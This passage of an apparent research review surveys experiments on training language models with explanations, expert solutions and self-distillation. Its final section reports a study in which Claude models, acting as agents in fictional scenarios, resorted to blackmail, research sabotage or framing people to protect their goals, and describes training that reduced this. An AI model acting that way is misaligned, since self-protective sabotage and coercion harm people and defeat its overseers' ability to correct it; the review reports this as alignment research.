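Each score is based on 500 test questions, so its standard error is about 2 points. The tables don't report variation across seeds, and they list the accuracy of label-only GPT-3 on e-SNLI with the tense cue as 76.0 percent in one place and 85.8 percent in another. If these are two runs of the same experiment, accuracy varies widely between runs. Still, explanations raised accuracy for all four cues on both CREAK and e-SNLI, which would rarely happen by chance.

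Ludan and colleagues also paired each example with an explanation written for another example with the same label. This produced a gain of 2.85 points on CREAK and e-SNLI, 28 percent of the 10.25 points gained with the real explanations. GPT-3's own explanations, written with the correct labels and ten human examples provided, worked nearly as well as human ones. They raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

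The results for smaller models are less favourable. Averaged over the same tasks and cues, explanations raised accuracy by 1.8 points for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, 5.1 with 6.7 billion, 8.5 with 13 billion and 6.3 with 175 billion. T5-base and BART-base mostly scored lower with explanations than without, whether or not the training data contained a cue.

For these small models, the loss of accuracy is a misleading measure of stability. T5-base trained with explanations scored 49.8 percent on ComVE without a cue and 50.1 percent with one. Its accuracy did not fall, but only because it was at chance level in both cases.

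### Why the two studies disagree

Ross and colleagues found small and mixed effects, while Ludan and colleagues found large gains. Model size accounts for part of this disagreement, since all the models that Ross and colleagues tested are smaller than the smallest GPT-3 model. Both studies tested the base versions of T5 and BART, and neither found a consistent benefit for them.

The cues also differ in strength. When Ludan and colleagues weakened one cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped GPT-3 only when the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. A word such as "sleeping" predicts the label far less reliably than a cue that is always right.

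This may also explain why more data had opposite effects. In an ordinary dataset, additional examples include many in which the cue points to the wrong label, so a label-only model can learn not to rely on it. A perfect planted cue has no such exceptions, so additional examples only reinforce it. With 1,000 training examples, label-only GPT-3 was 1.0 point ahead of GPT-3 trained with explanations on ComVE and SBIC, averaged over the length and tense cues. With 4,000 examples, the model trained with explanations was 8.4 points ahead.

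Finally, GPT-3 wrote its explanation before its answer, so the answer could depend on an explanation that was about the post's content and not the @ sign. The models of Ross and colleagues answered first. Neither study tried both orders, so the size of the effect of the order is unknown. Explanations therefore seem most useful against a strong cue in a model large enough to explain well. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contain such a cue may lose a little accuracy without any benefit.

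*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) uses Llama 3 models to compare SFT with two methods that train on judgments of good and bad answers. In one instruction-following test, with a planted cue in 90 percent of the training data, SFT scored 0.33 and the other two methods scored 0.37 and 0.40. The experiment did not compare training data with and without explanations.

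### Attacks

The main evidence on attacks is still the inconclusive e-CARE result, in which GPT-2 lost slightly less accuracy with explanations than without them. Ross and colleagues did not test attacks, but they cite a study by Chen and colleagues from the same year that did. In that study, one model picks out important words and a second classifies from them, with no written explanation. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) concerns explanations in the prompt, which do not change the model's weights.

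The attack on GPT-2 also differs from attacks on deployed models, because users normally can't access the word embeddings and can only change the text, for example by swapping words or adding a sentence. When a model explains before it answers, such a change could also cause a wrong answer by making the model write a bad explanation. It is not yet known whether training on explanations protects current models against this.

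### Repeated solutions and later training

Fine-tuning a released model on new data may damage what it learned before. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether this depends on how many times the model saw the same worked solutions. The question matters because well-known recipes for training reasoning models repeat a small set of solutions many times. The s1 recipe makes 5 passes over about a thousand solutions, and LIMO makes 15 passes over its set.

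Sheikh trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the base model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 94.7 percent of a separate set of 221 competition problems when made to reason first. The "drilled" model was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" model on 4,480 different solutions once each, in the same number of updates. The third model was trained on the same problems as the drilled model, equally often, but with a new solution each time. Sheikh then trained all three on material that does not teach mathematics. The table shows the percentage of the 221 problems each model solved when forced to begin a reasoning trace on every problem.

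| Stage | Drilled | Once-trained | New solution at each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on solutions | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| After one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| After 20 updates on instructions at three times the learning rate | 59.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| After 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers, at the same high rate | 22.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

Accuracy before the later training did not reveal the difference. The third model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one but was not damaged, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. A drilled model trained on each solution only 3.3 times on average was also nearly undamaged.

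With solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell even more in the two harsher stages, to 33.7 and 1.1 percent. Sheikh also found the effect with new sets of problems, a larger Qwen model and a model from another family. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, which varied widely. After the high-rate instruction training, the drilled model lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the once-trained one, depending on the set of solutions and the run.

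The later training suppressed the reasoning but did not erase it. A single update on new worked solutions brought the drilled model back up from 59.3 to 84.7 percent, and five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98 percent of the gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on reasoned replies to everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, worked equally well. Prompting the model by adding "Wait" whenever it stopped too early was less effective, recovering 41 percent of the extra loss after the instruction training and only 6.5 percent after the bare-answer training.

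Sheikh looked for a sign of the damage before the later training by measuring how far each model θ had moved from the base model. The measure B takes solutions that the base model wrote and averages, over their tokens, how much less probable the trained model finds them:

B(θ) = average of [log p_base(token) − log p_θ(token)]

B was 0.111 for the drilled model, which corresponds to a token being about 10 percent less likely (e^−0.111 ≈ 0.895), and close to zero for the two unharmed models. Most of the change came from the drilled model assigning higher probability to words it would have chosen anyway. This increase alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the damage. Another model reached three quarters of that B after training once on solutions sampled to be especially typical of the base model, and it kept its accuracy.

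New solutions at each visit prevented the damage in every stage Sheikh tried. Mixing the original solutions into a gentler later stage, at 6.25 percent of each batch, cut the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. All of this training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Full fine-tuning might behave differently.

The experiment also concerns a skill that the base model already had. On a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens, the drilled model initially reached only 37.9 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for the once-trained model. The harshest later stage then eliminated the skill in all the models.

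Sheikh compares ways of presenting solutions but doesn't include a label-only group, so the results don't show whether the effects of training last longer with explanations than without them. They do suggest a risk with small datasets of explanations, which developers often train on several times.

### Losing the reasoning trace

A reasoning model can also stop writing reasoning traces when later training contains none. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response contained an explanation followed by the answer, but not the separate block in which these models normally reason. Training on explanations can therefore teach a model to skip its reasoning if the explanations are placed in the final response.

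Twist and colleagues count a trace as valid if it is complete, non-empty and clearly separate from the answer, even if its reasoning is unsound. The table shows the share of responses with a valid trace after fine-tuning in each model's default format, averaged over two seeds, for chemistry and for GSM8K word problems.

| Model | Valid traces in chemistry (%) | Valid traces on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
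| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0 | 58 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0 | About 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | About 60 | 45 |

In chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B improved to between 50 and 57 percent accuracy while their traces disappeared, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B solved 80 percent of all problems and 98 percent of those where it wrote a valid trace, which implies that it solved only about 53 percent of the rest. The model could still reason well but did so less often, though it may also have skipped the trace more often on harder problems.

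Llama-R1-8B's default training format leaves out the reasoning block. When Twist and colleagues instead put an empty block before each response, the model kept valid traces much more often, on 71 percent of the chemistry questions and all the GSM8K problems. Qwen3-8B did better without the block.

One variant excluded the empty block from the training loss, so that the model was not trained to leave it empty. This preserved many more traces in most of the models, but Qwen3-8B did somewhat worse, peaking at 44 to 47 percent in chemistry. Another variant filled the block with reasoning that GPT-5 mini wrote after seeing the answer. This brought Qwen3-8B to 55 percent and kept nearly all of Llama-R1-8B's traces, but Olmo-3-7B produced valid traces on only 22 percent of GSM8K problems, fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning. In most of its failures, Olmo-3-7B began a trace and did not finish it.

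## Expert solutions as training data for reasoning models

Twist and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on explanations can stop a reasoning model from writing traces. Training on expert solutions carries a similar risk, because people usually write them after they have finished reasoning and leave most of the reasoning out. Developers still want to use them because experts have solved many problems from which models learn nothing through RLVR.

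### Problems that RLVR cannot use

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

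Hard training sets contain many problems that the model never solves. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 attempts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and the model failed all 64 attempts on 31 percent of them. Ordinary RLVR also can't use problems that ask for a proof, because they have no final answer for a program to check.

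A stronger model could supply traces for these problems, but the developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use, which leaves solutions written by people. Contest solutions are easy to find online, but new solutions from specialists are expensive. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) note in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that a single example could cost $1,000 or more, so a practical method has to work with a few hundred examples.

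### Direct imitation of human solutions

The simplest approach is SFT on the human text. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested it using 50 problems from an online forum for contest mathematics. Former contest solvers volunteered to write detailed solutions. For comparison, the researchers took one correct trace per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, choosing traces of roughly similar length.

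The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model without reasoning training, and gave each copy 64 attempts at each of 256 problems from two American contests, AIME and HMMT. The majority vote in the table counts a problem as solved if the most frequent of the 64 answers is right.

| Model and training data | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
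| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning model's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29 | 33.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51 | 15.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88 | 10.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, non-reasoning model's solutions | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26 | 14.84 |
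| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained, with 20 traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.38 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger non-reasoning model | – | – | 11.72 | 16.14 |

For version 1, the volunteers wrote out their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would give, following instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models. Version 2 divided each solution into phases with headings such as "But wait..." for an obstacle and "Let's try another approach." Version 3 added a section near the start that works through special cases or a much simpler form of the problem, as teachers often do.

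In Version 4, the volunteers rearranged the steps of their solutions to follow the order in which a reasoning model might discover them. A person who has already solved a problem tends to state the conclusion and then support it. A reasoning model may instead find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

None of the rewrites helped. The four pass@1 scores differ by at most 1.6 points, and a score near 5 percent on 256 problems has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The gap of about 14 points between training on the traces and training on the human solutions is much too large to be chance. But SFT on the human solutions may have left the model's ability roughly unchanged, since the same base model scored 5.38 percent without any training when its prompt contained 20 of the reasoning model's traces.

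Each model was trained for 50 updates, each using all 50 solutions. Sheikh found that much less repetition can make a skill fragile under later training. But the traces were repeated just as often, so repetition doesn't explain why they worked better.

Direct imitation also failed for other models. Mendes and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions to 417 contest problems. The model became very good at those problems but worse at new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the solutions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on human solutions and then applied RLVR. The model performed worse than with their own method, both before and after RLVR.

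### Expanding the solutions with DAIL

Mendes and colleagues argue that before a model trains on expert solutions, they must be turned into text that the model could plausibly have written itself. Their method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), addresses two defects. The first is that experts leave gaps that a human reader can fill. For example, one geometry solution in their data uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. The second is that a model filling such gaps while looking at the solution may add forced steps, which reach the known result without deriving it. In one case, the model dropped the irrational part of an expression because the known answer had none.

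DAIL starts with two copies of the same model. The student sees only the problem, and the teacher sees the problem and the expert solution. They write the expanded solution together, one token at a time:

1. The student proposes a token.
2. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, it stays.
3. Otherwise, the teacher replaces it with a token drawn from its own probabilities.

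The text therefore keeps the student's habits wherever they are compatible with the expert solution, and the teacher chooses the tokens elsewhere. The teacher also takes over when its probabilities are spread over several tokens, because no proposed token can then reach the 0.8 threshold. Thresholds of 0.99 and above produced more correct answers, but the text then often cited "the reference solution," which the model won't have when it is used.

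For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, text written by the teacher alone worked slightly better than text from the mixed method. Mendes and colleagues prompted the teacher to derive every intermediate result and never mention the solution. The expanded texts were about four times as long as the originals. Qwen3 models required the mixed method, and for these the researchers kept only the first 256 tokens of each text, since full traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

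### The contrastive loss

Ordinary SFT on the expanded text would teach the forced steps along with the good ones. DAIL instead minimises, at every token of the text,

L = KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ negative reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and q over the possible next tokens v, it is

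KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The first term of the loss pulls the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, which still sees the expert solution. The term is zero if the two distributions are identical. The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from the text alone, because they include the likelihood of every alternative token.

The second term pushes the student away from a negative reference. This is another copy of the model, which is given the problem, the final answer if there is one, and a list of intermediate numbers and expressions that a program extracted from the expert solution. The list leaves out the reasoning between them, so this copy tends to jump from one known result to the next. A continuation that is more likely under the negative reference than under the teacher is probably a forced step, and the minus sign makes the student less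 likely to write it.

The coefficient γ is 0.1, which keeps the correction gentle. For a given token position, the loss is lowest when the student's probability for v is proportional to

(teacher(v) / negative(v)^γ)^(1 / (1 − γ))

Suppose the teacher gives two continuations equal probability, but the negative reference gives 0.8 to the first and 0.1 to the second. Under the ideal student, the second is then 8^(0.1/0.9), or about 1.26, times as likely as the first. Over a long solution, many such small differences could add up.

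### What DAIL improved

The 417 contest problems come from AIME papers from 1985 to 2023, and their solutions come from a community wiki. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed all 32 attempts at each problem. For the Qwen3 models, Mendes and colleagues used a second dataset of 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by the American olympiad coach Evan Chen. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tests with 400, 100 and 60 problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@128, in percent.

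| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| GRPO on the same 417 problems | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| GRPO on more than 40,000 other problems | 7.7 / 27.8 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 12.0 / 41.7 |
| DAIL on the 417 problems | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

DAIL raised pass@128 by 4.3, 5.0 and 11.6 points on the three tests, or 13, 12 and 22 percent in relative terms. Mendes and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31 percent for their Qwen models. Across the three tests, the DAIL model solved 29 more of the 560 problems than the untrained model. That difference would be significant in a McNemar test unless the two models' results differed on more than 39 percent of the problems, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gain. However, the table includes only one training run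 per method.

After DAIL, the model could solve more problems in 128 attempts (pass@128), but its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) hardly changed. This is useful if a program can check the attempts, but much less useful to someone who asks a question once. GRPO on the large dataset instead raised pass@1 slightly and lowered pass@128 on every test, much as Yue and colleagues had found for RLVR.

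GRPO learned something from the 417 problems because the model occasionally solved a few of them. Mendes and colleagues believe the model overfitted to these lucky successes. Once the expanded texts were ready, DAIL took about 0.1 hours on an H100 chip per pass over the data, compared with 277.6 hours for GRPO.

On the proof problems, DAIL raised the pass@128 of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at most of the trace-length limits, and the trained models roughly matched the untrained ones with half as many tokens. Ordinary RLVR could not have produced this result because it has no reward for a proof.

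The effects outside mathematics were mostly small. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, pass@1 rose from 34.1 to 35.1 percent for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3 it rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points at token limits of 512 to 2,048 and fell by 0.4 points at 4,096. These changes are well within sampling error. Mendes and colleagues also report pass@128 gains of 1.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen3, but this measure shows little about scientific reasoning, because random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions would almost always find the right answer at least once in 128 attempts.

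It is less clear which part of DAIL produces the gains. On BeyondAIME, the full loss gave a pass@128 of 46 percent, the first term alone gave 44, and no training gave 41, so the second term accounts for two problems out of 100. Showing the model only the final answer, asking it for a solution and applying SFT to the result made the model worse than before, which agrees with the damage Lee and colleagues found from reasoning towards a known answer. The expert's reasoning therefore seems to matter as well as the model's own wording.

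DAIL also requires a competent model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker in mathematics, stayed at 24 percent pass@128 on BeyondAIME, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64 to 0.47 percent.

### Partial solutions as hints before reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues use human solutions to prepare a model for RLVR. Their method, reference-guided fine-tuning (ReGFT), puts the first 80 percent of a human solution's sentences in the prompt as a hint and leaves out the last 20 percent, which usually contain the answer. The model must solve the problem from the beginning in its own words, and a program keeps the attempts with the right answer.

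The model then trains on these solutions, without the hints, and on correct solutions that it found unaided. Wu and colleagues include only problems that the original model solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts. After this, they train the model with RLVR, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples more selectively.

With hints, the model solved 70.8 percent of the 4,428 problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 68.6 percent without them. It solved 5.85 percent of the problems only with hints and 3.61 percent only without them, so another 64 attempts without hints would probably have solved some of the 5.85 percent. The net gain of 2.2 points is a safer estimate of what the hints added. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't follow some of the advanced arguments and that the checking program rejected some correct answers.

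The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Own solutions" means SFT on solutions that the model found without hints.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| Own solutions | 62.1 | 46.8 | 31.3 |
| ReGFT | 60.0 | 47.8 | 31.3 |
| RLVR only, 16 attempts per problem | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| RLVR only, 64 attempts per problem | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
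| Own solutions, then RLVR with 64 attempts | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| ReGFT, then RLVR with 64 attempts | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

This is one of the closest modern equivalents of comparing labels with labels plus explanations, because RLVR uses only the final answers. The human solutions added 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5 points to RLVR with 64 attempts. All three differences are gains, but they could be chance, since the two AIME tests have only 30 problems each. Increasing the attempts from 16 to 64 added more on every test than the human solutions did, without any human text. Wu and colleagues also found that ReGFT's advantage persisted with up to 1,024 attempts per problem in testing, whereas the advantage of training on the model's own solutions shrank.

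### Teachers that learn to explain

DAIL uses the model to expand a solution without first training it for that task. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) instead trained a model specifically to write explanations. Their employer, Sakana AI, compares this model to a good human teacher, who can explain a theorem without having to rediscover it.

The teacher receives a problem with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Its reward has two parts:

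R = R_solution − λ · R_surprise

R_solution measures how much probability a separate student model gives to the known solution after reading the problem and the explanation. The score combines the average over the solution's tokens with the value for the least probable token, so that many easy steps can't mask an incomprehensible one.

A teacher could maximise R_solution by copying the solution into the explanation. R_surprise discourages this by comparing the teacher's probabilities for each token of the explanation, given the solution, with those of a student that sees only the problem and the explanation so far. The divergence is large where a step makes sense only to a reader who knows the result. R_surprise targets the same forced steps as DAIL's negative reference, but it does so while the teacher writes the explanation rather than when the student learns from it.

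Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had it explain about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They fine-tuned students on its explanations and compared them with students trained on traces that came from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and had been cleaned up by another model. They averaged the scores over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student | Untrained (%) | DeepSeek-R1 traces (%) | 7B teacher's explanations (%) |
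|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1,000 examples | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 17,000 examples | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 examples | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 17,000 examples | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

The explanations worked even for a student more than four times the size of the teacher. But with 17,000 examples, their lead over DeepSeek-R1's traces was only 1.8 to 2.9 points, and on AIME it was a single problem for each student. The lead was larger with 1,000 examples, which suggests that the explanations are most valuable when there are few of them.

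In another test, the researchers sampled 16 explanations per problem from the teacher before its reinforcement learning, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The students' accuracy correlated with the rank of their explanations at 0.89, and the top-ranked set already gave 90 percent of the gain from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The reward therefore identifies useful explanations fairly well. But the experiments don't include a student trained directly on the known solutions, so they can't show how much the explanations added to those solutions.

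### On-policy self-distillation

DAIL, ReGFT and Sakana's method train the student on a finished text, whereas on-policy self-distillation trains it on its own attempts. The student attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model, given extra information, assigns probabilities to every token of the attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards those of the copy. This gives the student a signal at each token, even if the attempt fails, and requires no larger model.

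In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used error messages from failed programs and the model's own successful attempts as the extra information, not human solutions. They reported 48.8 percent accuracy with Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a reference solution to a copy of the student model. The copy only assigns probabilities to the text the student writes. In their example, the student must find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and the copy also reads that f′(x) = 6x + 2, so the answer is 14. If the student writes "6x − 2," the copy should give the minus sign a low probability. Training took little compute because the student's attempts were only 1,024 tokens long.

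Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 from 61.8 to 64.8 percent. GRPO raised it to 64.0 percent, while SFT on the reference solutions lowered it to 59.8. The self-distillation and GRPO scores are the best from any point in each run, and self-distillation scored 63.4 after 100 steps. A stronger model wrote the reference solutions, so this experiment does not test human prose, but it shows that SFT on concise solutions can lower accuracy even when a model wrote them.

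### Later tests of self-distillation

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated both experiments with more controls. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, hiding only half of the test cases during training. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained and tested on different problems, self-distillation lowered accuracy on the unseen problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points for three models, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, averaged over four seeds.

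The mathematics experiment varied the copy's input. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes a trace, that can be turned off. The student always trained with this mode off, while the copy used either setting. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three contests in both modes.

| Copy's thinking mode | Solution shown to the copy | Accuracy, thinking on (%) | Accuracy, thinking off (%) |
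|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| On | Correct reference | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| On | Reference for another problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Off | Correct reference | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Off | Reference for another problem | 64.9 | 19.1 |

The full gain remained when the copy saw the wrong solution or none, as some gains did in the earlier tests with corrupted explanations. The student's large improvements with thinking off came from turning on the copy's thinking mode. The student learned to write long reasoning even with its own thinking mode off, sometimes including the marker that closes a reasoning trace. The reference solution had no measurable benefit, and when the copy's thinking mode was on, it made the student's thinking-off results worse than giving the copy no solution.

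Zhao and colleagues had found that SFT on solutions from the same source lowered accuracy, but here it left accuracy at 63.0 percent with thinking on and raised it to 50.0 percent with thinking off. The harm from SFT therefore depends on the details of the data and training.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that reference solutions can reduce accuracy when the student trains with its thinking mode on. All five reasoning models they tested lost accuracy on the same contests, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. When a larger model guided Qwen3-1.7B, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 39.2 percent if the larger model could not see the solution, but fell to 35.0 percent if it could. Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy when it trained with thinking off, which helps explain why Zhao and colleagues saw no harm.

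The loss was greater when the copy was given a full solution than when it was given only the final answer. It appeared mainly when the trained models could write 32,000 tokens or more. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as the originals or better. Kaur and colleagues traced this to points in the text where several continuations are plausible. A copy that has the solution has little need to reconsider, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe." When the copy was given a full solution, the typical share of such points fell from about 8.3 to 3.5 percent, and the trained models checked their work and backtracked less.

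Several methods from autumn 2026 try to fix this. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that students had also begun to cite a reference they couldn't see. The researchers adjusted the copy's internal activations to suppress such mentions and encourage reconsideration, which returned both behaviours to their original rates and raised accuracy above that of ordinary self-distillation. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) showed that replacing one valid solution with another can greatly change the copy's probabilities. They improved results by averaging over partial views of the solution. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) also trained the student to attend to the same parts of the text as the copy, and gained 5.0 to 8.4 points over ordinary self-distillation.

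These gains are hard to interpret because ordinary self-distillation can score below the untrained model. Adhinarta and colleagues used a control in which the copy is given no solution or the wrong one. The same control would show whether models trained with the newer methods learn from the reference solution.

### Style, missing steps and missing search

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why human solutions are hard to learn from.

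Du, Kisačanin and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style hurt the results, since several volunteers wrote the 50 solutions. Their best evidence is that having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edit version 4 raised pass@1 from 4.47 to 7.82 percent with one prompt and to 10.03 percent with another, even though the second edit cut the average length by more than half. Joshi, Magen and colleagues' theory of mixed sources also predicts some harm from inconsistency. But the common headings of version 2 didn't help, and training on thousands of uniform solutions from a non-reasoning model brought the base model only to about 12 percent. A consistent style may prevent some damage, but it doesn't produce the ability that training on 50 reasoning traces did.

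Mendes and colleagues emphasise missing steps in explaining why expert solutions can be poor training data. Their expanded solutions worked where the originals failed, but the expansion changed the wording as well as the amount of detail, and DAIL also changed the loss. Missing steps are a less convincing explanation for the poor results from the volunteers' solutions, which were already about 3,000 tokens long.

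The lack of search and self-correction best explains the harm to models that already reason. When Kaur and colleagues changed only what the guiding model could see, accuracy and backtracking both fell. Search may also explain why wrong traces are useful. When Du, Kisačanin and colleagues trained on 50 traces that ended in wrong answers, pass@1 was 21.21 percent, at least as high as with correct ones. Removing the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" left pass@1 at 18.70 percent, so the model had learned something other than the phrases themselves.

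However, written signs of search are not enough. Version 2 of the human solutions contained failed approaches under clear headings, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct added self-checks to thousands of its own solutions, but neither dataset had the same effect as the traces. Someone who already knows the solution and adds a mistake for the reader isn't searching, and the text may not show how to recognise a bad approach before knowing the right one.

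Search also doesn't explain all of DAIL's gains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved without long traces, and the Qwen3 models were trained on only the first 256 tokens of each expanded solution, which leaves little room for backtracking. Training on these openings may mainly teach the model which approach to try first.

No experiment has yet varied style, detail and search separately. Researchers could do this by recording experts thinking aloud as they solve a problem for the first time, then having a model rewrite the transcripts in its own style while keeping every step and false start. Comparing models trained on the transcripts, the rewritten versions, and versions without the false starts would show how much each property matters.

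## Training on the reasons for a behaviour

Developers train models on text that explains why an action is right, much as an expert solution explains why an answer is right. For example, the text might explain why an assistant should not deceive its employer to avoid a shutdown. Such decisions have no answer key, so researchers measure how the model behaves in situations unlike its training examples.

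Examples of a behaviour don't fully determine what a model learns from them, and training on even trivial examples can change its answers on unrelated subjects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one fine-tuned to support teams from coastal American states and the other to support teams from the South. The original model nearly always rated its support for gay marriage 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, but both copies occasionally rated it 1.

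### Reasons in Claude's training data

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from doing harm to protect themselves or their goals. In the tests, the model works as an agent in a fictional organisation. It learns of a threat to its goal and comes across an unethical way to remove the threat, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases, averaged over three sets of scenarios.

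Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude refused the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on those transcripts. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. Claude refused the unethical option in these transcripts too, but wrote more about its ethical reasons.

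In another dataset, which was much less like the tests, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to relax a rule that requires human approval for large defensive measures. Claude discusses the trade-offs and explains why it should not choose the threshold itself.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions (%) |
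|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct behaviour with fuller reasons | About 30 million | About 3 |
| The same method with more data | About 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |
| Advice, without the final rewriting step | – | 19 |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset about 28 times its size that resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. A model trained on data that closely resembles a test may improve only on that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from them.

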